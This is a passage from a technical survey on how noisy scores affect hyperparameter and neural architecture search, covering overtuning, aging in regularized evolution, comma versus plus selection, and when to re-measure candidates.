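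When some recipes have noisier scores than others, average quality can also fall. Suppose a search tries recipes A and B equally often. About 80% of runs that score 70% come from A, but 99.7% of runs that score 74% come from B. As the search continues and the winning score rises, the incumbent's average quality over retrainings drops from nearly 70% to 69%.

### How often overtuning happens

To see how common the problem is, Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of hyperparameter searches: FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, PD1 and the data from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). The searches tried settings at random or from a fixed grid, and each collection included scores on separate test data.

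About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1, and about 10% had severe overtuning. These shares exclude the 38.5% of all runs in which the best incumbent improved the test score by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by such small improvements would make relative overtuning unstable or undefined. But the excluded runs include searches that never improved on their starting point and may have ended below it, so the figures do not measure the share of all searches that did harm.

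The FCNet collection showed almost no overtuning, whereas more than half of the runs in TabRepo and in Nagler and colleagues' data showed some, and more than 15% showed severe overtuning. Part of the measured overtuning may come from noise in the test scores. Because the test sets are finite, the best test score among earlier incumbents is partly luck, which makes the final incumbent look worse by comparison.

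In a closer analysis of 14,400 runs from Nagler and colleagues' data, there was less overtuning with more data and more thorough scoring. Using 5,000 observations instead of 500 cut the odds of any overtuning by about 47%. Longer searches raised the odds at first, but the effect levelled off. Flexible methods such as boosted trees and neural networks were more prone to overtuning than a simple linear model.

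Stopping early had only a modest effect. For one search method scored by five-fold cross-validation, it reduced relative overtuning by about 24% in cases where overtuning occurred. Schneider and colleagues suggest that early stopping can also prevent a search from finding better settings.

### Why Kaggle competitions show little harm

Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, shows contestants their scores on a public part of the test set while they work, then uses their scores on a private part for the final ranking. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites these competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting.

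Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for overfitting in 120 competitions and found little sign of it. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores were nearly equal. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest of these competitions, public and private scores differed by about 1 point in two competitions, and the public score was higher in only one of them.

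The exceptions mostly had small test sets or non-random splits. One competition had a public test set of 90 items. Another had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but from only seven people.

The size of the selection set explains much of the contrast with Schneider and colleagues' results. The one large competition with inflated top scores, on predicting insurance purchases, had 59,657 public test items, so at an accuracy of around 55% the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. The smallest searches in Nagler and colleagues' data had 500 observations, and a single 80/20 split leaves 100 of them for selection. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points.

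The two studies also measure different things. Roelofs and colleagues compare scores and deliberately leave out changes in rank, because chance can reorder many submissions with nearly equal scores. Their results are strong evidence against large inflation, but they don't show how often the best submission won. If the leaders are nearly equal in true quality, though, picking the wrong one makes little difference to quality.

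Another explanation is that similarity between models lowers the effective number of candidates. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

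Searches produce models that make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues took 20 random designs from an architecture search on CIFAR-10, with a mean accuracy of 96.8%. Two designs were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes were independent. They calculated that this similarity makes it safe to test about ten times as many models on the same data.

The number of classes may also matter. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that more classes make a test set harder to overfit, although a few queries chosen in response to earlier scores can still overfit it in principle. Schneider and colleagues found less overtuning with many classes than with two in TabZilla and TabRepo. But those collections also used a different performance measure for many-class problems, so the comparison does not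 isolate the effect of the number of classes.

### Reshuffling the data splits

Most hyperparameter searches score every candidate on the same selection items. Nagler and colleagues instead tested drawing a new random split into training and selection data for each candidate.

Reshuffling gives up some of the benefit of a paired comparison, in which luck common to all candidates cancels out. But similar settings often share luck that very different settings don't, so a fixed selection set may happen to favour a whole region of poor settings over all the good ones. Reshuffling makes each candidate's luck more independent, which gives at least one of the good settings a better chance of a favourable split.

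In Nagler and colleagues' theory, reshuffling a single 80/20 split leaves the noise in each score unchanged but cuts the correlation between two candidates' errors to a fifth. In their simulations, reshuffling helped when the candidates' true qualities differed little and their errors were not strongly correlated.

They then ran random searches of 500 settings on two-class tabular data. The main measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Reshuffling a single split found settings about as good as those found by standard five-fold cross-validation, which trains each candidate five times on different parts of the data. Reshuffling the folds of cross-validation made little difference, as the theory predicts, because cross-validation already uses every item once for selection. With log loss, which penalises confident mistakes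 heavily, reshuffling usually made results worse on small samples.

Schneider and colleagues' reanalysis of the same data separates reshuffling's effect on which candidate is chosen from its effect on how inflated the winning score is. Across all settings, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning. For single splits scored by ROC AUC, however, it cut the odds of overtuning by about 23% and brought the final choice 0.6 points closer to the best candidate tried. In that setting it also increased meta-overfitting by 5.5 points, because more independent noise inflated the winning score.

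### Why a separate selection set can hurt

Another proposed remedy is to guide the search with one set of items and choose the final winner on a second set. The second set provides fresh evidence, but the search can't use its items, and a final choice that ignores the first set discards information. In the normal model with equal noise, a researcher with two sets of 50 items chooses best among fixed candidates by combining them into one score on 100 items. Choosing the winner by its score on the second set also inflates that score.

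Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Lévesque tuned support vector machines, an older type of classifier, on 118 datasets. Holding out a separate selection set led to worse final models, which Lévesque attributed to having less data left for the search.

Žegklitz and Pošík (2015), in *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, found little benefit in setting aside data to choose the final formula in an evolutionary search. On six datasets, they compared several ways of dividing the data, with 96 runs of each. Using all the training data both to guide evolution and to choose the final formula was the best method, or among the best, on every dataset. On one artificial dataset, its median test error was 5.5%, compared with 9.4% when half the data was used to guide evolution and the other half to choose the formula.

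On that dataset, the standard method's median training error was 5.4%, so a separate set had little overfitting to prevent. On a dataset of forest fires, the standard method did overfit, with a median training error of zero and a median test error of 2.13, but it still ranked among the best. Žegklitz and Pošík tried only an equal split of the data, and a smaller second set might have impaired the search less.

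## Aging in regularized evolution

In an evolutionary search, a candidate with a high score keeps producing children, so one lucky training run can influence thousands of later ones. Real and colleagues' method limits this by removing the oldest member of the population in each round, however high its score, so that every candidate has a fixed lifespan. They call the method *aging evolution* or *regularized evolution*.

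### The algorithm step by step

The population is a queue of P trained networks. A separate list, the history, records every network the search has trained. The program starts by training and scoring P random designs, then repeats the usual loop: it draws S members at random, copies the design of the highest-scoring one with one mutation, trains the child from scratch, and scores it. It adds the child to the back of the queue and to the history, then removes the oldest network from the front of the queue.

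The search ends when the history reaches a planned size. The program then returns the network with the highest score in the whole history.

A mutation either reconnects one part of the network to a different input or replaces one operation, such as a convolution, with another. In 5% of cases, the program leaves the design unchanged and trains it again.

*Non-aging evolution* differs only in that it removes the lowest scorer among the S sampled networks instead of the oldest network in the population.

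In their main experiments, Real and colleagues used P = 100, S = 25 and 20,000 networks, which took about a week on 450 graphics processors. These values of P and S were the best of five combinations they tried. They left the tuning runs out of their plots to avoid selection bias.

### How many children a lucky network has

With these settings, the top scorer becomes the parent in about 22% of rounds, the second-best in 17% and the third-best in 14%. Together, the ten highest scorers produce 93% of all children.

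With aging, a network stays in the population for 100 rounds and has about 22 children if it is the top scorer throughout. Without aging, the program almost never removes the top scorer, because all 25 draws would have to pick it. A network that was in the starting population and stayed on top for the remaining 19,900 rounds would have about 4,400 children.

Few networks would keep the highest score that long, because a luckier or better one usually appears first. How soon that happens depends on how lucky the leader was. Suppose every new network is exactly as good as the leader, and noise raised the leader's score by some number of standard deviations.

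| Leader's luck, in standard deviations | Average number of new networks until one beats it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44 |
| 3 | 741 |
| 4 | 31,600 |

Among 20,000 equally good networks, the chance that noise raises at least one score by four standard deviations or more is about 47%. Without aging, such a network could remain the leader until the search ends. A lucky leader is replaced sooner if new networks are truly better. If its score is three standard deviations too high, it lasts for 741 networks on average when new networks are only as good as it is, but for 44 when they are better by one standard deviation of the noise.

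A network can still reproduce after it loses first place, but its share of children drops quickly as others overtake it. With ten networks ahead of it, it becomes the parent in fewer than 2% of rounds.

### Two explanations for why aging might help

Real and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they describe as speculation.

According to the *diversity explanation*, aging renews the whole population every P rounds. This prevents a lucky network from drawing the search towards its design for long, so the search explores more alternatives.

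According to the *retraining explanation*, a design can survive past its lifespan only through its children, which the program trains from scratch. A design that scored well by luck will usually score worse when retrained, and its line will die out, while a design that trains well repeatedly will persist. Real and colleagues therefore describe aging as a form of *regularization*, meaning a method that stops a learning system from fitting noise.

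In a made-up example, design L has a true accuracy of 70% but scored 74%, while design M has a true accuracy of 72% and scored 72%. Without aging, L stays ahead of M and has more children for as long as both remain. With aging, both networks are removed after 100 rounds, so L's lucky score gives it extra children for only one lifespan. Those children get their own scores. If mutations change little, L's children average about 70% and M's about 72%, so M's descendants start to win more of the tournaments.

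The retraining explanation needs some qualification because most children are not exact copies of their parents. A top network has 22 children in its lifespan, and only about one of them comes from the 5% of cases in which the program deliberately leaves the design unchanged. Selection therefore mostly tests whether a family of similar designs trains well, and less often whether one particular design does.

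Aging also cannot remove item error, because a design that happens to suit the selection images keeps that advantage each time the program trains it.

### What Real and colleagues' experiments found

The main evidence comes from small experiments on ordinary processors, in which each network trained for only four epochs. Real and colleagues compared the two versions in five settings. Three used greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with increasingly large sets of possible network designs. The other two used MNIST's handwritten digits and a greyscale version of ImageNet.

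Aging gave significantly higher accuracy in four of the five settings, all but ImageNet, where training took so much compute that the runs were kept very short. In the two settings with the largest sets of designs, every aging run beat every non-aging run. In a separate comparison on greyscale CIFAR-10, aging also did better for most of the population and sample sizes tested.

The outcome measure was the average test accuracy of the 100 networks with the best validation scores. Using test images removes the inflation from selecting on the validation images, and averaging over 100 networks makes the result less dependent on a single winner. But these were the same trained networks that the search had scored, so any benefit from a lucky training run remained. The results therefore show that aging found more accurate trained networks, but don't directly show that it found designs that train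 better on average.

A direct test would be to retrain the top designs from the aging and non-aging versions with new seeds and compare how far their scores fall. Real and colleagues retrained enlarged designs from aging evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, but that comparison did not include the non-aging version.

The full-scale comparison had only three runs: one with aging, one without aging but with similar settings, and one without aging that used settings from an earlier study. The run with aging did best, but with one run of each kind, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was luck.

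### The toy problem

Real and colleagues also built a problem without neural networks to check whether aging could help with noise. A candidate is a string of D bits, and its true quality is the share of bits that are zero. Its score is that share plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which they chose to match the noise they had seen in network training. Each search scored 10,000 strings.

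For each string length D, they tuned the two versions separately, with 100 simulations for each combination of settings, and compared the best averages. The versions performed similarly on short strings. Aging was never worse, and its advantage grew with string length.

Longer strings make the search harder because there are more bits to set and each bit has a smaller effect on the score. With 10 bits, flipping one bit changes the true quality by 0.1, or ten standard deviations of the noise, so the better of two neighbouring strings almost always scores higher. With 100 bits, one flip changes it by 0.01, and the worse of two neighbours scores higher about 24% of the time. Aging's growing advantage on longer strings therefore fits the idea that it helps when noise hides small improvements.

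Every change from one to zero in the toy problem is a real improvement, so a search doesn't need diversity to escape misleading peaks, as it might among network designs. The toy result is therefore better evidence than the network experiments that aging helps with noise. But Real and colleagues report no noise-free version of the test, so we can't tell how much of the advantage depends on noise. The test also can't separate the two explanations, because aging both renews the population and requires good strings to be scored again.

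The amount of noise may differ in other searches. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) reports results for 500 network designs, each trained with five seeds. The standard deviation of a design's final validation accuracy across seeds averaged 0.0016, about a sixth of the noise in the toy problem. Even so, one training run per design was not enough to rank the best designs reliably.

### Can noise be separated from diversity?

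Noise can itself create a need for diversity. *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (White, Nolen and Savani, 2020) showed this with NAS-Bench-201, a table of results for all 15,625 designs in a small search space. The table includes three training runs of each design, so researchers can simulate a search without training anything. White and colleagues compared the usual single-run scores with less noisy averages over all three runs.

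They used *hill climbing*, which tries every design one change away from the current one, moves to the best and stops when no neighbour is better. A design where it stops is called a *local optimum*.

| Scores on CIFAR-10 | Local optima | Starting designs that led to the best design |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| One run | 55 | 6.7% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.7% |

A design that scores high by luck looks like a peak when the designs around it have ordinary scores, and a greedy search can get stuck there. Exploring more widely helps the search escape these false peaks, so the benefit attributed to diversity may partly come from countering noise.

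White and colleagues also ran regularized evolution, with 300 evaluations per search and 200 repeats. On two other benchmarks, hill climbing beat it and all the other methods after the researchers reduced the noise. This suggests that some of the more elaborate methods are useful mainly because scores are noisy. The result is weak evidence about aging, because hill climbing differs from regularized evolution in many other ways and White and colleagues did not test regularized evolution without aging. In *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search*, Dushatskiy, Alderliesten and Bosman (2022) found that less noisy scores improved the results of every search algorithm they tested. This confirms that noise harms the search, but not that aging is the right remedy.

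A better experiment would run both versions of evolution under three kinds of scores. With noise-free scores, any advantage of aging would have to come from diversity that helps for reasons unrelated to noise. With fresh noise at every training, both explanations could apply. With *frozen noise*, where a design always gets the same lucky or unlucky score, retraining an exact copy would only repeat that score, so an advantage would have to come from renewing the population.

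In the closest later comparison, *Guided Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search With Efficient Performance Estimation* (2022) tested three removal rules on NAS-Bench-201, with five runs of each and the rest of the search unchanged. Its search uses a quick estimate made before training to choose which one of several children to train.

| Network removed | Mean validation accuracy | Standard deviation across runs |
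|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 91.56% | 0.05 |
| Lowest scorer | 91.30% | 0.23 |
| Highest scorer | 90.59% | 0.46 |

Removing the oldest model gave the best and most consistent results, but its lead of 0.26 points over removing the lowest-scoring model is just short of significance at the 5% level. The comparison also used validation accuracy, the same measure that guided the search, so it does not test whether the winners were overrated. The study attributes greater exploration to aging, but it did not vary the noise.

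### Keeping or discarding parents

Mathematicians have studied a similar choice under the names *plus selection* and *comma selection*. In the simplest case, one parent produces λ children per generation. Plus selection keeps the best of the parent and its children. Comma selection discards the parent and keeps the best child, even if that child scores worse than the parent.

Aging lies between these two rules. Like comma selection, it eventually discards every candidate, but a parent first stays in the population for P rounds and competes with many others.

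Jorritsma, Lengler and Sudholt (2025) proved in *Comma Selection Outperforms Plus Selection on OneMax with Randomly Planted Optima* that discarding the parent can help under frozen noise. Their problem modifies OneMax, which scores a string of n bits by its number of ones. Each string has a small probability p of receiving a fixed bonus d. The bonus is permanent, so rescoring a string gives the same result.

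Plus selection stays on a string with a bonus until it finds another string that scores at least as well. Comma selection can leave that string as soon as a generation contains no exact copy of it. For large n, each child is an exact copy with probability about 1/e, or 37%. With ten children, about 1% of generations contain no copy.

The theorem is about the time needed to reach a score somewhat below n, not the time to find the best string. Under its conditions, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, comma selection needs on the order of n ln n evaluations and plus selection needs on the order of (n ln n)/p. If one string in 100 has a bonus, plus selection needs on the order of 100 times as many evaluations.

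For comma selection to have an advantage, λ must be large enough for it to make progress but small enough that some generations contain no copy of the parent. If λ is too large, comma selection behaves like plus selection. Jorritsma and colleagues also proved that, when the target is not too close to the optimum and comma selection is efficient, its advantage is at most on the order of n ln n.

This limit depends on all bonuses being equal. Once plus selection has found one string with a bonus, it can move through others with the same bonus almost as if the bonuses weren't there. Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling (2024) instead drew the size of each bonus at random in *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height*. Plus selection then tends to replace a string with one that has a larger bonus but often fewer 1s, and each is harder to leave than the last. For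 normally or exponentially distributed bonuses, the time it needs grows faster than any power of n, while comma selection still needs only on the order of n log n evaluations.

Random bonuses are more like the luck of a training run. These proofs show that replacing parents can help even when rescoring a copy gives no new information, which supports the diversity explanation. But the proofs assume that only a few strings have a bonus, whereas training noise affects every design. They also cover only a single parent, without tournaments or a lifespan of 100 rounds.

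Theoretical results do not support discarding parents, known as comma selection, in general. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) concludes that mathematical work had provided little convincing evidence for the practice. Jorritsma and colleagues also cite a result that comma selection is no better than plus selection on Jump, a standard problem in which the search must cross a gap of poor solutions to reach the best one.

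### When a lucky score does little harm

An old lucky score can be surprisingly harmless when each evaluation draws fresh noise. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) studies a search with one parent and one child per round. The parent keeps its first score until a child scores at least as well, so the search has no aging.

Their test problem, LeadingOnes, counts the ones before the first zero in a string of n bits. With probability q, noise flips one random bit before the program reads the score. In the simplest version, where each mutation flips exactly one bit, the expected time to find and correctly score the best string is at most about

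(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)².

If half of all scores are noisy, this upper bound is six times its noise-free value, but it still grows only as n². For 100 bits, it is about 60,000 rounds.

The proof shows why a lucky score doesn't last. A parent's score can be too high only if noise flipped a particular zero to one. A mutation that flips the same bit produces a child whose true fitness equals that score. A mutation picks this bit with probability 1/n, and the child is scored without noise with probability 1 − q, so the expected wait is at most n/(1 − q) rounds. For 100 bits and q = 0.5, that is 200 rounds. Antipov and Doerr argue that the common fear of lasting harm from one noisy score had little rigorous support beyond two studies of an algorithm modelled on ants.

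The argument holds only if the search can find a candidate whose true quality is as high as the lucky score. But among network designs, improvements may be small compared with the noise, and a lucky score may be higher than any design's true quality.

*Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (Lengler and Ravi, 2026) studies a model in which improvements are rare. Esteban Real, the first author of the regularized evolution paper, suggested the model. A child's true quality equals its parent's plus a normally distributed change with mean −δ and standard deviation 1, so most mutations lower quality. The child's score is its true quality plus noise with standard deviation σ. The program does not use aging. It picks a parent at random, scores one child and removes the lowest scorer from the population.

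Lengler and Ravi prove that, without noise, progress per evaluation falls roughly in proportion to (log μ)/μ as the population size μ grows, at least until μ reaches e^δ. The best population size then appears to be one. In simulations, noise greatly slowed small populations, by several orders of magnitude when δ = 5 and σ = 2. This slowdown shrank quickly as populations grew, and the best population size increased with the noise.

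The model's assumptions show why a single candidate does so badly in this case. Only about one child in 3.5 million is truly better than its parent, but about 1.3% score higher than a parent whose own score is accurate. These children are on average 3.8 units worse than the parent, and in a population of one, each would replace it. In a larger population, a child that scores high by luck replaces only the lowest scorer.

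This suggests that a large population can give some protection against noise without aging. However, Lengler and Ravi choose parents uniformly at random, so in a population of 100 a lucky candidate has a child in 1% of rounds, compared with 22% under Real and colleagues' tournaments. Lengler and Ravi's proofs also cover only the noise-free case, and they leave open whether the best population size seen in the simulations would persist in the long run.

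Discarding old lucky scores is not always enough to fix a search that removes the worst candidate. *The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search* (2015) analyses such a search on OneMax, which is the toy problem with ones and zeros exchanged. If the normally distributed noise is large enough, a population that relies on mutation alone cannot solve OneMax efficiently, even though the program rescores its members.

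### Recent searches without aging

Some recent searches that use language models to write and revise programs still keep their best candidates indefinitely. *RankEvolve* (2026), for example, searches for better document retrieval programs. It sorts programs into a grid by length and by how much they differ from the others, and each cell holds one program until another scores strictly higher. The grid maintains diversity without aging, but a program with a lucky score could occupy its cell for the rest of the search.

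A leader can hold back a search even when its high score is not due to luck. *PACEvolve* (2026) describes a search for mathematical formulas in which the program regularly deleted the records of weak ideas. The best idea so far was never deleted, however, so it kept influencing later attempts even if it was a local optimum. The remedy was *backtracking*, which returns the search to an earlier state. Backtracking slightly hurt the best runs because it left less time for refining promising ideas. Aging has a similar drawback, since it also removes leaders whose high scores are accurate.

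### The final choice is still overrated

Aging removes lucky networks from the population but not from the history. The algorithm returns the network with the highest of all 20,000 scores, even if that network left the population long ago. If all the networks were equally good and their scores had independent noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point, as in the toy problem, the winner would be overrated by about 4 points. With the standard deviation of 0.16 points measured in *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, the winner would be overrated by about 0.6 points.

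Real and colleagues partly checked for this by taking the top 20 designs from each search, enlarging them and training them for 600 epochs instead of 25. The new scores did not depend on luck in the original training runs. But because the networks were larger and trained for longer, we can't tell from the change in score how inflated the original scores were.

AmoebaNet-A was the evolved design with the highest validation accuracy. Its error on the CIFAR-10 test set was 3.34% ± 0.06%, compared with 3.41% for NASNet-A, a design of similar size found by reinforcement learning. On ImageNet, which was not used in the search, AmoebaNet-A reached 82.8% accuracy and NASNet-A reached 82.7%. AmoebaNet-A was therefore a good design, but its advantage over NASNet-A was small.

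Real and colleagues chose another design, AmoebaNet-C, using CIFAR-10 test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test set was then no longer held out for that design, which they intended to evaluate only on ImageNet.

Without rescoring, a researcher may also pick the winner of the wrong search. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes evolutionary searches for ways to combine small language models to write code. The searches scored each candidate once per generation on 25 problems, so one lucky answer added 4 percentage points. When the study replaced single scores with averages over five runs, the scores of its main configurations fell by 5–7%. The best candidate after rescoring did not come from the search that had recorded the highest score.

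## Whether to measure candidates again

A search can use its next measurement on a new candidate or on one it has already scored. Measuring a candidate again makes comparisons more reliable but leaves fewer measurements for new ones. The best balance depends on how noisy the scores are and on whether the search makes one choice or hundreds in a row.

### More candidates or more measurements of each

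Suppose a researcher can afford M measurements and gives k of them to each of N candidates, so that N × k = M. Since averaging divides the noise variance by k, the real part of the winner's expected lead in the normal model becomes

κ(N) × s² / √(s² + e²/k),

where s is still the spread of true quality and e is the noise in a single measurement. The table gives this lead for 100 measurements and s = 1.

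| Candidates | Measurements of each | Real gain, e = 2 | Real gain, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.30 | 2.12 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.39 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.30 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.06 | 1.16 |

When the noise is twice the true spread, measuring 25 candidates four times each is a good choice, and anything from 10 to 50 candidates comes within about 7% of it. When the noise is half the true spread, measuring every candidate once is best.

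The formula is correct only if repeats reduce all of the noise, so it overstates the gain from repeats on the same items, which don't reduce item error. If half of the noise variance in the e = 2 column is item error that differs between candidates, measuring 25 candidates four times gives a gain of 1.05, less than the 1.12 from measuring 100 candidates once.

### Many generations favour single measurements

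The table describes a single choice. In a search with many generations, repeated measurements also reduce the number of generations, and that loss usually outweighs the benefit of more accurate scores.

The breeder's equation implies that measuring each candidate k times can raise progress per generation by a factor of at most √k. But with a fixed measurement budget and population size, it also divides the number of generations by k. If the noise is twice the true spread in quality, measuring four times instead of once raises progress per generation by 58% but leaves a quarter as many generations, so total progress falls by about 60%. This assumes that mutation restores the spread each generation and that making new candidates uses none of the budget.

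In machine learning, building a new candidate often takes far more compute than measuring it. If building one takes as much compute as ten measurements, measuring each candidate four times gives about 24% more progress than measuring it once, for the same total compute. Repeated measurements are therefore worthwhile when a search spends days training a network and minutes testing it. They are an inefficient way to reduce training noise, because each repeat then requires another training run, which takes as much compute as a new candidate.

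*Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (Wang and Lu, 2026) tested the trade-off with CMA-ES, a method for searching over numerical settings. CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them and moves the distribution towards a weighted average of the best. With 40 settings, it draws 15 candidates per generation, so 8,000 measurements allow 533 generations if it measures each candidate once, but only 53 if it measures each ten times.

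Wang and Lu's method keeps the generations but changes the weights. Ordinary CMA-ES weights each candidate by its rank, while their method uses the average weight the candidate would get over many noisy rankings. For example, if the top half shared the weight equally, a candidate that would reach the top half in 60% of rankings would get 60% of a full share. To estimate these weights, the program measures at most one candidate again per generation, stores the differences between repeated scores, and uses them to simulate 32 rankings. It first checks how much repeated measurement changes the ranking, and uses ordinary CMA-ES if the ranking is stable.

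Wang and Lu compared methods on 1,350 benchmark problems and on six other tasks with 50 seeds each. Their method beat measuring each candidate ten times in 86% of comparisons and measuring each five times in 79%. It beat ordinary CMA-ES, which measures each candidate once, in only 54%. On the six other tasks, it was never significantly better than ordinary CMA-ES and was significantly worse on one, digit recognition. These results support measuring once much more strongly than they support the new weights.

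However, CMA-ES averages over several good candidates in each generation, which cancels some of their luck. Many evolutionary searches lack this advantage, and repeat measurements may help more in those that copy one winner at a time.

### Keeping the incumbent's first score

The incumbent is a special case because the search compares it with every new candidate. If the search never measures it again, one lucky score can block many better candidates.

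In the running example, the winner of 100 candidates scored 82.5% on 100 items but has a true accuracy of 72%. Suppose it becomes the incumbent, and the search scores each child on 100 new items, with 4.6 points of noise. The search can compare each child with the stored 82.5% or measure the incumbent again on new items each time.

| Child's true accuracy | Chance of beating the remembered score | Chance of beating a new score |
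|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3% | 38% |
| 72% | 1.1% | 50% |
| 74% | 3.2% | 62% |

With the remembered score, 97% of the better children are rejected, but a better child is ten times as likely to pass as a worse one. With new scores, it is only 1.6 times as likely. This ratio matters because most mutations do harm. If nine children in ten are 2 points worse than the incumbent and one is 2 points better, about 85% of replacements based on new scores lower the true accuracy. Replacements based on the remembered score are very rare, but slightly more than half of them are improvements.

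Arnold and Beyer (2001), in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, found both effects in a mathematical model of a (1 + 1) evolution strategy, in which one parent produces one child at a time by adding normally distributed changes to a list of numbers. The child replaces the parent if it scores better. The goal is to approach a target point in a space with very many dimensions, and the noise in the scores is normally distributed.

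If the algorithm never measures a parent again, the parent becomes *overvalued*, because a lucky score lets it survive for a long time and a child with an unlucky score never replaces it. In the extreme case where mutations change nothing, the parent's score after t rounds is the highest of t scores for the same candidate, which is the winner's curse with equal candidates.

Overvaluing the parent led to long periods without progress, as Arnold and Beyer expected. But the search that kept the parent's old score did at least as well per generation as the one that measured the parent every time, and clearly better under heavy noise. With very noisy scores, re-measuring the parent made the average step harmful for almost every mutation size. Keeping the old score never made the average step harmful, and it needed half as many measurements.

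Some overvaluation of the parent can help, because the average child is worse than its parent and a child that looks slightly better is probably just lucky. An inflated parent score raises the threshold a child must beat. Arnold and Beyer calculated that the best average threshold is the point at which the child's expected improvement, after shrinkage, is zero. In their model, overvaluation raises the threshold beyond this point, so they suggest that measuring the parent again occasionally may be better than doing so every time or never.

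Overvaluation can also disrupt a search that adjusts its own mutations. A common rule makes mutations larger if more than a fifth of children succeed and smaller if fewer do. With an overvalued parent, few children succeed whatever the mutation size, so the rule keeps shrinking the mutations. In one of Arnold and Beyer's runs with 40 dimensions, mutations shrank towards zero, and only two of the roughly 1,500 steps after the 500th brought a true improvement.

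A search can also require a child to beat its parent by a set margin before accepting it. Qian, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *On the effectiveness of sampling for evolutionary optimization in noisy environments*, cite a proof that a margin of one point is enough to solve OneMax efficiently, even if noise flips one random bit before every measurement. Under another kind of bit-flipping noise, the time needed grows exponentially despite the margin. Some language-model systems use similar acceptance tests ("Repeated selection on one validation set in self-improving language-model systems").

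### How a remembered score protects progress

In most mathematical studies of noisy evolution, the search measures the parent again in every round. Antipov and Doerr showed how much measuring again can harm the search on LeadingOnes, which counts the ones before the first zero in a string of n bits.

Without re-measurement, the search with one parent and one child described in the section on aging needs time of order n² for n bits, even if a constant share of measurements is noisy. Sudholt proved that with re-measurement, the tolerable noise rate is at most of order log(n)/n². For 100 bits, ignoring constant factors, that is about one noisy measurement in 2,200.

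Antipov and Doerr explain the difference with an example, given here for 100 bits:

1. The parent starts with 50 ones, followed by a zero, and has a correct score of 50.
2. A mutation changes bit 25 to zero, so the child's true score is only 24. When the program measures the child, noise happens to flip bit 25 back. The child scores 50 and replaces the parent.
3. A search that remembers the 50 now rejects almost every child that scores less. If a mutation damages one of bits 26 to 50, the child scores far below 50 and is lost. The 25 ones in those positions stay intact until a mutation repairs bit 25, and the search is back where it was.
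4. A search that measures the parent again finds a score of 24. Bits 26 to 50 no longer affect the score, because they come after the first zero. Children with damage there also score 24, and the search accepts them as ties.

If each mutation flips one random bit, the search has only a 1 in 26 chance of repairing bit 25 before it damages any of bits 26 to 50. The remembered score is wrong for the current parent, but it correctly records what the search had achieved and can soon achieve again.

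Measuring the parent again adds a second way to lose progress. Noise can make a bad child look good whether or not the parent is measured again. But as *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018) points out, a new measurement can also make a good parent look bad, and a worse child can then replace it.

Antipov and Doerr checked the theory with 128 runs per setting on strings of up to 512 bits. Noise flipped each bit independently, and they stopped runs after 100n² rounds, where n is the string length. With noise in about one measurement in 512, the search with re-measurement never solved the 512-bit problem and reached 59% of the maximum score on average. The search without re-measurement solved the problem as fast as it did without noise. With noise in about 63% of measurements, the search with re-measurement reached less than 10% of the maximum, while the search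 without it still solved the 512-bit problem in every run.

The proof does not cover the second noise level. For independent bit flips, the theorem holds for an average of at most about 0.39 flipped bits per measurement, and the experiments used an average of one. Only one run, on 256 bits, missed the time limit, because its parent had three hidden zeros that a mutation had to repair all at once. It finished with 40% more time.

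### How far the result carries over to machine learning

In Antipov and Doerr's model, noise changes the candidate, and the program measures the changed version exactly. Qian and colleagues call this *prior noise*. A lucky score is therefore the true score of a very similar candidate. Most noise in machine learning is closer to *additive noise*, which changes the score and not the candidate, so there may be no similar candidate whose true score is that high.

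LeadingOnes is also unusual in that one wrong bit makes all later bits irrelevant. A program written by a language model may behave like this if one bug stops it from running and hides how good the rest is. A network's accuracy usually changes more gradually, so measuring again would put less earlier progress at risk.

Arnold and Beyer's model uses additive noise, which is closer to machine learning, and it also favours keeping the old score. But it assumes that noise shrinks as the search approaches its target. In machine learning, the noise often stays about the same while the improvements get smaller. Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, ran two search methods with constant noise on a ten-dimensional version of the same task. Noise did not affect early progress, but every noisy search eventually stopped getting closer to the target, and did so earlier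 when there was more noise. An overvalued incumbent is therefore likely to be a bigger problem late in a search, when few children are good enough to beat a lucky score.

The theorems also concern a wasteful kind of re-measurement, in which the search replaces the old score with the new one. A researcher would normally average them. If the incumbent with the 82.5% score gets nine more measurements that average 72%, its overall average is about 73%. The lucky score makes up only a tenth of that average, which is a much more reliable score for new candidates to beat than a single new measurement.

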